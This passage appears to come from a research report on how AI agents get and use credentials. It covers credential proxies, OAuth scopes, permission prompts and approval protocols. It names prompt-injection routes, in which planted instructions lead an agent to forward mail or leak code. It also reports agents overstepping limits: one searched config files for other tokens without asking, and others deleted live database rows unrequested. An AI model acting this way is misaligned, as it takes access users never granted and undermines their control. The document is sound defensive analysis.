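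NVIDIA's descriptions of how OpenShell handles credentials have changed over the year. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* said the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables", which would let it print them. In June, NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* promised to hide credentials from the agent, most clearly for requests to AI models. The current documentation says the variables contain placeholders. In Classmethod's *I tried to have NemoHermes read a private repository*, a developer printed the GitHub variable inside an OpenShell sandbox and got a placeholder. Vendors use "inject" both for putting a real key into the sandbox and for adding it to outgoing requests, so it is worth printing the variable in any similar product too.

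OpenShell can also limit misuse, because its rules can cover the type of request as well as the destination. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* includes an example rule that refuses deletion requests under a particular path. A similar rule could stop the agent from deleting a branch through GitHub's standard programming interface. That rule alone would not be enough, because the agent could also delete the branch with a Git push to github.com or through GitHub's newer GraphQL interface, which uses the same type of request for deleting as for reading. NVIDIA's ready-made GitHub settings make github.com read-only, which should block the harmful push but also the pushes a coding agent needs to deliver its work.

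### No measurements of the cost

Docker, Infisical, Anthropic and NVIDIA describe their designs but give no figures for how often agents complete tasks with and without a proxy, how much delay the proxy adds or how many requests it breaks. Pluto Security and Classmethod checked whether credentials stayed hidden, but not whether agents could still do their work. Anthropic reports that the median wait for an agent's first output fell by about 60% after its redesign, but the improvement came from starting containers only when a session needed one.

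The recovered share, *r*, is therefore unknown for credential proxies too. It is probably high for work with GitHub and low for work on websites. Researchers could measure it by running the same coding benchmark with the token in the sandbox and with it behind the proxy. They should also record the time agents spend on certificate errors, since an agent may get around an error and still finish the task.

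### The phone bill behind a proxy

Docker's credential proxy can handle the email step of the phone-bill task, but the user has to set it up. By default, Docker allows connections to every address ending in googleapis.com, including Gmail's API. However, its built-in Google credential covers only AI services and Google's token server, so a request to Gmail would have no valid token. The user would have to register a mail token as a custom secret, along with a command that fetches a new token when the old one expires.

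OpenShell can renew the token itself. In NVIDIA's example, a token for Microsoft's mail interface lasts an hour, and OpenShell replaces it ten minutes before it expires. With either product, the agent could then send the email each month without a new login. The agent would have to use the programming interface, because SMTP, the traditional protocol for sending mail, isn't web traffic and the proxy doesn't supply credentials for it.

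The phone company's website needs a form login and a cookie, so the agent cannot fetch the bill. Each month, the user has to enter the password, enter the code, download the bill and put it in a folder the agent can read. Over twelve bills, the user takes 48 steps, compared with 25 or 37 with 1Password's autofill, and the agent handles only the email.

A user could combine autofill for the phone company with a proxy for the mailbox, as long as the browser saves the bill where the sandboxed agent can read it. The proxy would hide the mail token, but an agent that followed an instruction planted in a document could still send messages in the user's name. It could also forward the whole mailbox unless the token was limited to sending.

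## OAuth scopes for Gmail, GitHub and other connected services

The mail token that a credential proxy hides usually comes from an OAuth grant, which lets outside software use part of an account without the password. The token's scopes are named permissions, such as reading mail, that limit what it can do. A proxy makes the token hard to steal, but an agent can still use it for anything the scopes allow, whether for the user or for an attacker.

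### From registration to token

A company that wants its agent to send mail through Gmail first registers the agent with Google and declares the scopes it wants. When a user links their mailbox, the agent's software opens a Google page in the browser. The user signs in there, so the agent never handles the password. Google then shows the user a consent screen that lists the scopes. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The software exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without the user. Google refuses any request that the scopes don't cover.

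Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, adapts these steps for connectors. The agent's software sends the connector a request without a token. The connector rejects it with a response that shows where to get authorisation and should list the scopes the request needs. The software then identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its maker has published its details, so the maker doesn't have to register separately with every service. The browser then opens and the user consents as before.

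Each token works at only one connector. The software must name the connector when it requests the token, and the connector must reject tokens issued for any other service. The connector also must not pass on the user's token, so one that relays requests to Gmail needs a separate Gmail token.

A connector can start with few permissions and ask for more later. If an agent with permission only to read tries to send, the connector returns an error that names the missing scope. The software then requests a new token with both the old and new scopes, and the user may have to consent again. Users whose agents only read never have to grant permission to send, but an unattended task can stall when it first needs a new permission. The Model Context Protocol specification advises connectors to name all the missing scopes at once so that users don't have to consent several times. If the connector's first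 refusal names no scopes, the software requests every scope on the connector's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but whether it is depends on the connector's developer.

Companies can skip individual consent. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator can authorise a connector once, and employees then have it from their first login.

### What Gmail's scopes separate

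Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail. The table compares the six that matter most to an agent that handles mail.

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels only | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | All messages | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | No |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes | No |
| mail.google.com | All messages | Yes | Yes |

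No Gmail scope is limited to a single thread or recipient, so an agent with permission to read mail can read the whole mailbox, and one with permission to send it can write to anyone. The closest alternatives are the scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. These scopes apply only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it, so they don't suit an agent that works while the user is away.

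The list also has no scope that lets an agent write drafts but not send them. A user who wants to check every message before it goes out has to trust the agent's software to stop at the draft, because Gmail would accept a request to send it.

Separating permission to read mail from permission to send it can limit the damage from a planted instruction. An agent with only gmail.send can't follow an instruction to forward the user's mailbox because it can't read the messages, though it could still send unwanted mail or leak whatever information it already had. An agent that answers the user's mail needs both permissions, so narrow scopes offer much less protection for correspondence than for simple errands.

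### One repository, one team or one file

GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens offer finer control. The user chooses which repositories a token covers and which kinds of action it allows in them. If an attacker tells an agent to copy private code into a public repository, the attempt fails unless the token covers that repository. An agent allowed to push code to a repository can still delete branches there. Creating the token also takes more work than clicking through a consent screen.

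Microsoft Teams similarly lets someone who owns two teams allow an app into one but not the other (Longo, Verna and colleagues, *Lost in Permissions*, 2026). For Google Drive, the drive.file scope covers only files that the app created or that the user opened with it. Google's reviewers have asked some developers to use drive.file instead of wider Drive scopes, and Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* includes guidance for them.

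A user can pick a repository, team or file before the work starts, but an agent often has to search a mailbox to find the messages it needs. That may be why Gmail has no scope for a single thread. It doesn't explain why Gmail has no scope for a single recipient, since a user who wants to email an accountant already knows who the accountant is.

### Which services have an interface

The bigger limit on usefulness is that many services have no connector. Anthropic listed more than 950 connectors in Claude's directory in July 2026, but connectors are unevenly spread across types of work. Stein found that 67% of published agent tools were for software work, which made up only a small part of what Comet's users asked for.

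In the Comet data studied by Yang and colleagues, twelve websites or groups of sites that normally require an account received 49.3% of agentic queries. The table groups them by whether an ordinary user's agent could do the same work through an API. The grouping is a judgement based on what these companies have generally offered outside developers, and they change their terms often.

| What the interface covers | Sites | Share of agentic queries |
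|---|---|---|
| Most of the work | Google's document editors, email, X, Canva, Notion | 27.8% |
| Some of the work, or only some accounts | LinkedIn, Instagram, messengers, Facebook, Canvas | 17.7% |
| Little or nothing for learners | Coursera, NetAcad | 3.8% |

If only the top row counts, connectors could recover 27.8 of the 49.3 points. That puts *r*, the recovered share of account-dependent tasks, at 0.56 and retained usefulness at 0.79. Counting the middle row in full would raise *r* to 0.92. The lower value of *r* is probably more accurate, because LinkedIn makes up more than half of the middle row and its open interface lets an app post for the user but not search profiles, the most common professional networking query. Instagram's interface is for professional accounts, and Facebook's mainly serves business pages.

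Both figures leave out small sites, where coverage is probably worse. Most phone companies, utilities and shops have no public interface to a customer's account. Amazon has interfaces for sellers and advertisers, but no general one that lets a shopper's agent place orders. In the European Union and Britain, the law requires banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts, so a personal agent has to go through one of those companies. If another 10% of queries needed accounts at small sites without interfaces, *r* would fall from 0.56 to 0.47 and retained usefulness from 0.79 to 0.69.

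New connectors can appear quickly once an interface exists. Stein notes that an unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic's and eight months before OpenAI's. Connectors are also getting easier to write. Coding agents helped create 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. But a volunteer could write the calendar connector only because Google already had an interface. For a phone company without one, a connector would have to log in to the website as the customer, which would bring back the problems of passwords and sessions.

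### Connectors that ask for more than they need

A connector's maker chooses its scopes, and the user can usually accept or refuse them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compares the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support the actions those connectors offered. The table shows how many operations each set allowed.

| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: needed | Claude: requested | Claude: needed |
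|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested scopes that none of their actions needed, so removing those scopes would not have made the connectors less useful. ChatGPT's scopes would have allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product offered only reading. Claude's extra Drive scope was optional. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed their connectors since 2025.

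Ordinary apps also often request more access than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 Google Workspace apps and found that most requested unrestricted read and write access but needed only a small part of the data. It inferred those needs from the apps' descriptions, so the comparison is approximate. Longo and colleagues found many Microsoft 365 apps that requested access across a whole organisation, and some that lacked permissions their stated purpose required.

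Surplus permissions are risky because agents may use them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a temporary error.

MiniScope is a program that sits between the agent and the services. It starts with no permissions, works out the smallest set of scopes the agent's plan needs, asks the user to grant them and then checks every call. Its checks added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such systems should be judged by how often they block legitimate work and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks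 they stop. The MiniScope simulation gives some idea of the burden, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agent completed.

### When no grant is the smallest

Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish what each scope allows. For example, an agent can list Google Analytics account summaries with either of two scopes. The read-only scope allows 73 operations across three services, while the editing scope allows 148 across two. Each allows operations that the other doesn't, so the better choice depends on whether the user worries more about changes or about the number of services exposed.

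About 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these are not the rates users would encounter. When six recent models chose from lists of sufficient grants, they avoided needlessly large ones in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

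A permission's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. It classified each outcome by whether the agent could cause it alone, only with someone else's participation, or not at all.

| Agent and mode | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Possible for the agent alone |
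|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's editing tool, but the agent can still change files by running commands, so the restriction blocks none of the outcomes. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line and with it most of what the agent could do. In Codex, asking for approval keeps almost every outcome possible as long as someone is there to approve. Chen and colleagues did not test OAuth scopes or measure completed tasks, but the same distinction applies to connectors. An approval step takes the user's time but keeps possible the tasks that withholding a scope would rule out.

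### Limiting the recipient or the amount

An OAuth scope normally permits a type of action, such as sending mail, without limiting the details. Other software can add limits before the request reaches the service. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules about the content of each call. For the phone-bill task, a rule could allow the agent to send mail only to the accountant's address.

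A language model writes the rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Conventional software then checks each revision. Revisions that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, but any that would allow something new need approval. An attacker who fools the language model therefore still can't widen the rules without that approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even with every widening of permissions approved automatically. Only 6% of permission revisions needed approval. Without attacks, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, with a slight drop for some models. A cruder defence that removed whole tools reduced task completion more and stopped fewer attacks. That comparison is direct evidence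 that coarse permissions reduce usefulness, although the main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model.

Developers have to add such checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents, and found that they limit which tools an agent has but by default do not authorise each call. Progent also can't stop a thief who copies the mail token and contacts Gmail directly, because Gmail doesn't enforce the rule.

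### Permission for one transaction

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a permission specify a particular transaction, so the service can enforce the limit itself. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), such a request contains structured details of what the user is authorising. For a payment, these could include the payee and the amount.

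Support for the extension is limited. It is not among the standards that the Model Context Protocol specification builds on, and Gmail's scopes offer nothing similar. Payments are the main exception. European rules already tie a customer's approval of an online bank payment to its amount and payee, and ChatGPT Wallet asks users to approve each purchase.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026) doubt that the extension would suit agents. Users would have to approve every call separately, and some details are unknown when the task starts, such as the amount when someone asks an agent to transfer a quarter of their bank balance. Their alternative, PAuth, sends the user's request to every service involved. Each service uses a language model to work out which calls the request implies and refuses others unless the user approves them. Services also sign the data they return, so the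 next service can check where it came from.

For the phone-bill task, the phone company would sign the bill. The mail service would then check that the message was going to the accountant and that the attachment was the signed bill. In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 calls that had been altered or were not part of the task. Of the harmless tasks, 44 required at least three calls, so PAuth could save the user many approvals. An agent could still fail a task for reasons other than these checks. PAuth also needs each service to run a language model and provide the necessary interface, which the phone company does not have.

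A more modest proposal is to let services identify the agent. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes work by South and colleagues that extends OAuth with separate credentials for agents, each with limits that others can audit. A service could then treat the agent's requests differently from the user's.

### Proving that a person approved

Limits on single transactions often rely on the user's approval, so the service needs to know that the approval came from a person. A code sent by email proves little if the agent can read the mailbox. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service would need to tell the user's approval from one forged by the agent.

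One proof assumes the worst case, in which the agent has taken over the user's computer. It shows that if everything the user sends to the service passes through that computer, no protocol can guarantee that an approval is genuine. The user needs a trusted device that the agent doesn't control. The device also has to prove to the service that it created and holds the key used to sign approvals, or the agent could register a key of its own. Common authenticator apps and hardware wallets generally don't meet these requirements.

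Countersign, a prototype, uses an app on an iPhone or Android phone, or a Ledger hardware wallet. The user approves an action with a button or a biometric check, the device signs the approval, and the service checks the signature. The core code is only about 1,000 lines for the service and 150 for each type of device. The main obstacle is that each service would have to adopt it.

If Gmail itself asked for approval before sending an agent's email, the user could approve a message to their accountant on their phone. This would take one step, the same as approving it in the agent's own window, but Gmail could verify that the user had agreed to that message. The agent also couldn't send anything while the user was unavailable. Breckenridge and colleagues define a stricter version that stops users who find the requests tiresome from handing the approvals over to the agent.

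### The phone bill with a sending scope

The email half of the phone-bill task needs only gmail.send if the user supplies the accountant's address. If the agent has to find the address in old messages, adding gmail.metadata is enough, because the headers contain senders and recipients. With these two scopes, the agent can't read the body of any email, so it can't tell the user what the accountant said in reply.

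Since the phone company has no connector, the user still has to fetch the bill or let the agent sign in to its website. In the table, linking each connector takes two steps, signing in and consenting, and each email takes one approval. This assumes the refresh tokens last all year, which the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't guarantee.

| How the agent gets the bill | Steps over twelve bills, including set-up |
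|---|---|
| The user downloads it and passes it on | 62 |
| 1Password signs in and supplies the code | 27 |
| 1Password signs in and the user enters a texted code | 39 |
| Through a phone company connector, if one existed | 16 |

A connector for the phone company would therefore save between 11 and 46 steps a year, depending on how the user gets the bill now. Its scope could also be limited to reading bills, whereas an agent signed in to the website could change the user's tariff or order a new phone.

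## How Claude Code users treated permission prompts

Sign-in forms, autofill and connectors all depend at some point on the user reading a request before approving it. The best data on whether people do this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can change files and run programs on a developer's computer. In Manual mode, formerly the default and described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

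### How often users said yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

Users could read every prompt and still approve nearly all of them, because most of a coding agent's commands are routine, such as running a project's tests. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, an attentive user would approve 99%. The automated check that Anthropic later built to replace the prompts allowed 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the company's March tests, so judging by approval rate alone would make it seem less careful than users.

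Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

### Rules that stop the questions

Claude Code users can avoid permission prompts by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking. The security company UpGuard (2026) explains that Claude Code also proposes these rules when a user keeps approving similar actions. A rule has to be broad enough to cover slightly different versions of a command, so a user who is tired of approving one Python script may end up allowing every Python script.

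In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean about 48% had a very broad rule, or only of those with a rule, which would mean about 24% did.

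Researchers outside Anthropic have found fewer broad rules in public files. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub and found that 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any Node.js (JavaScript) program and 2.6% allowed a direct shell. Even if these groups didn't overlap, they would make up less than a third of the files. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad permission to run commands in only 2.5% of 2,660 public agent set-ups, or 12.6% of those with the relevant kinds of configuration file. Both counts are compatible with Anthropic's, because a developer with many projects counts as a user with a broad rule if just one project has one, and people may tidy up files that they intend to share.

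Some of the rules are also less dangerous than they look. UpGuard warns about the 29% of files that allow the search command "find", because it can also run other commands. Kapner and colleagues assumed this was a risk too until they checked the documentation, which says Claude Code still prompts the user before using "find" to run or delete anything. Allowing "rm", the command for deleting files, is harder to justify, and 22.2% of the files in UpGuard's sample do so. Only 1.1% of the files contain any rule forbidding an action.

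Users can also turn off all the prompts with bypass mode. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who stopped the prompts for one harmless command and people who stopped them all. A more informative figure is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25%.

Some of the bypass sessions may have been quite safe because they ran in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises people to skip permissions only in isolated environments, and Docker's sandboxed agents run without prompts by default. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions were sandboxed.

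Some experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often.

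On an ordinary computer, though, loose rules for commands also weaken the protection of credentials. An agent allowed to run any Python program can write one that sends the passwords in a project's .env file elsewhere without triggering a permission prompt.

### One dangerous prompt

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

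According to figures Anthropic published, the testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the testers caught few of the commands that the check missed.

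Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This may be because people stop reading requests they see too often, or because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

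Even near the start of the session, only 17% of testers rejected a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Fatigue during the session may help explain the later fall to 5%, but it can't be the main reason for the poor result. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may have found the command hard to interpret or had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs. People protecting their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

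Anthropic also chose the commands and compared people with its own product. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the doubt is about how well the result applies to real work.

People were much more alert in a smaller independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of those needed for the day's tasks.

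Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and the participants' only task was to supervise the assistant. Claude Code's testers had coding to do, and their prompts showed commands.

In Yan's study, however, fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people who saw the request agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that reviewed every action individually. The comparison is uneven because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the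 request, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people answer rare prompts carefully.

When users catch few dangerous requests, permission prompts take a lot of their time for little protection. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved everything. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand of a coding agent's requests is dangerous. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests has to answer about 7,350 prompts for each one caught, which takes about 16 hours at eight seconds per prompt. At Yan's 59.6% catch rate, it would take under four hours.

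### Why auto mode replaced most prompts

Anthropic says that developers who wanted to avoid permission prompts could use a sandbox or bypass mode. A sandbox is safe, but developers must configure each new ability, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no maintenance but offers no protection. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto found that prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is the clearest reported case of people getting around an agent's limits because they found them annoying, though it comes from a customer story in a product announcement.

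In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. If the second model blocks an action, the agent tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October began extending it to most of its other apps.

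The first version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could have been from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of important systems, and it still recommends that people review risky changes to production infrastructure themselves.

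Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, based on how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. These aren't rates for all sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety system may also have flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

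Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval had been reducing these users' output by a fifth. But people who already write a lot of code with agents have the most reason to switch, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

### Secrets and private data

Surveys suggest that people review requests involving secrets more closely than ordinary commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Only 21% often did this when the agent wanted to open files containing secrets or other sensitive material, the smallest figure among the seven kinds of action. The largest, 36%, was for going online or calling an external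 API or connected tool, which is how a coding agent would normally use an account.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without a close look. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are rough.

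Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that software practitioners set firmer limits around personal data. In their survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Others gave blanket approval for most work but kept credentials off limits.

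People don't always keep to such limits when an agent asks. In Yan's experiment, about a third of those who approved every action let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require. The participants were not software practitioners, so this doesn't show that the people in the survey would break their own rules. If the people in the survey do keep to their rules, they give up tasks like emailing the phone bill to the accountant from their own mailbox, without using a workaround.

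### How agents get credentials

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments by users of OpenClaw, the personal agent whose users supplied the tasks for MyPCBench. Some users widened the agent's access and others narrowed it. One was getting it a phone number and a debit card, while another ran it on a rented server so that it could not read their files. A third wanted to stop a Mac from repeatedly asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do.

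Ma and colleagues found that users who were happy with how they supervised the agent had often set limits before the work began or checked the result afterwards. One user required a person to approve anything the agent sent but otherwise left it alone. Users objected more to questions in the middle of a task, particularly questions they had already answered or couldn't see. On one machine without a screen, for example, the approval windows never appeared.

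These posts show what some users did, but not how common it was. The same limitation applies to *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, in which Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. One post described an agent with its sandbox turned off and its credentials stored as plain text. The user may have found isolation too restrictive, but could equally have installed OpenClaw in a hurry. The study also collected 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer, including isolation and better handling of credentials, so at least some users wanted tighter limits.

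GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different credentials in configuration files that connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol. Among those that still worked, Google keys were the most common, at 19.2%, followed by login details for PostgreSQL databases, at 14%. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials.

GitGuardian (2026) notes in its announcement of the report that the instructions for connectors often include putting credentials directly in the configuration file. Many of the developers were presumably following these instructions, and leaving a key where the agent could read it was the easiest way to make the connector work. It would therefore be wrong to count the 24,008 cases as people defeating a restriction.

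Anthropic describes a case from its own records in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode blocks such searches. In Manual mode, a broad allow-rule could have let the agent search without a prompt and then use a credential that the user never meant to provide.

None of this measures how often people hand over a password because isolation has stopped their task. The closest evidence comes from American banks, which reported that customers had given agents their usernames and passwords. The banks did not say whether those customers had first tried a safer method.

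### From commands to logins

Claude Code's prompts mostly concern commands, and Anthropic says users can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Logins are much rarer. With 1Password's autofill and a linked mailbox, the phone-bill task needs about 25 approvals a year. A user with 20 account-dependent tasks a month, each needing two approvals, would answer 480 a year, or about two per working day. The decline Anthropic saw after 50 prompts in one session is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat login requests, unless the agent also asks about every page and click.

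A login request is also easier to judge than a command, because it names a website the user knows. 1Password adds a second safeguard, since it does not fill in a password on a site with the wrong address. But carelessly approving one login gives access to a whole account, while many commands affect only a few files.

Approving the monthly email to the accountant is closer to what Claude Code's users faced. Only the attachment changes, and after a year of correct emails the user may stop checking the address. A fixed rule on the recipient, like Progent's, would protect the user better than another identical prompt, and would take none of the user's time after the first month.

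People also get around a login restriction differently. Claude Code's users could loosen its limits with a setting or a click, while someone with an isolated agent has to paste in a password, sign in on the agent's behalf or switch to another product. Researchers could measure how often people paste in passwords by giving them an isolated agent and tasks that require logging in to dummy accounts, varying the number of steps in the handoff, and counting the passwords that end up in the chat.

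## How hospital staff and office workers got round access controls

Nobody has counted how often people give a password to an agent that lacks one, but researchers have studied a similar choice in workplaces for more than 25 years. An employee whose login doesn't give access to a file or system can wait for permission, leave the job undone or borrow a colleague's login.

### Passwords on hospital wards

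For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 IT and security staff. They saw passwords on sticky notes, a password taped to a device that a whole unit shared, and door codes written on the locked doors of emergency supply rooms. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent automatic logouts.

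Many of these tricks saved time. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. But the tricks also caused harm. Koppel had earlier documented doctors ordering drugs for the wrong patient because a computer was still open on another patient's record.

Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are the norm in healthcare. They collected examples but did not measure rates, so their study can't show how many staff break the rules or how often.

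*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) reports that 220 of 299 Hebrew-speaking medical staff (73.6%) said a colleague had given them a login at some point. All 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) had received one, compared with 57.5% of nurses. The table shows how often three groups gave each of two reasons.

| Role | Had no account but needed the system | Own permissions didn't cover the work |
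|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 56% |
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |

Students can change departments every week, but getting an account is slow. Doctors also pass administrative work to juniors whose accounts don't allow it. Nurses have more precisely defined duties, so it is easier to match their permissions to their work, and they can hand any other tasks to a doctor.

The 73.6% is probably too high for medical staff in general. Hassidim and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and Facebook groups, and only about 12% of the people who saw the survey answered it. If none of the others had ever received a login, the share among everyone who saw the survey would be about 9%. The question also covered a whole career, so someone who had borrowed a password once in ten years counted as a yes.

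In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), a study of a Dutch hospital, the researchers saw no one break the rule against sharing logins, and most interviewees denied doing so. One doctor said sharing a login didn't save enough work to justify the risk. But five members of the support team said staff did share logins, so some of the denials may have been untrue.

### Two explanations

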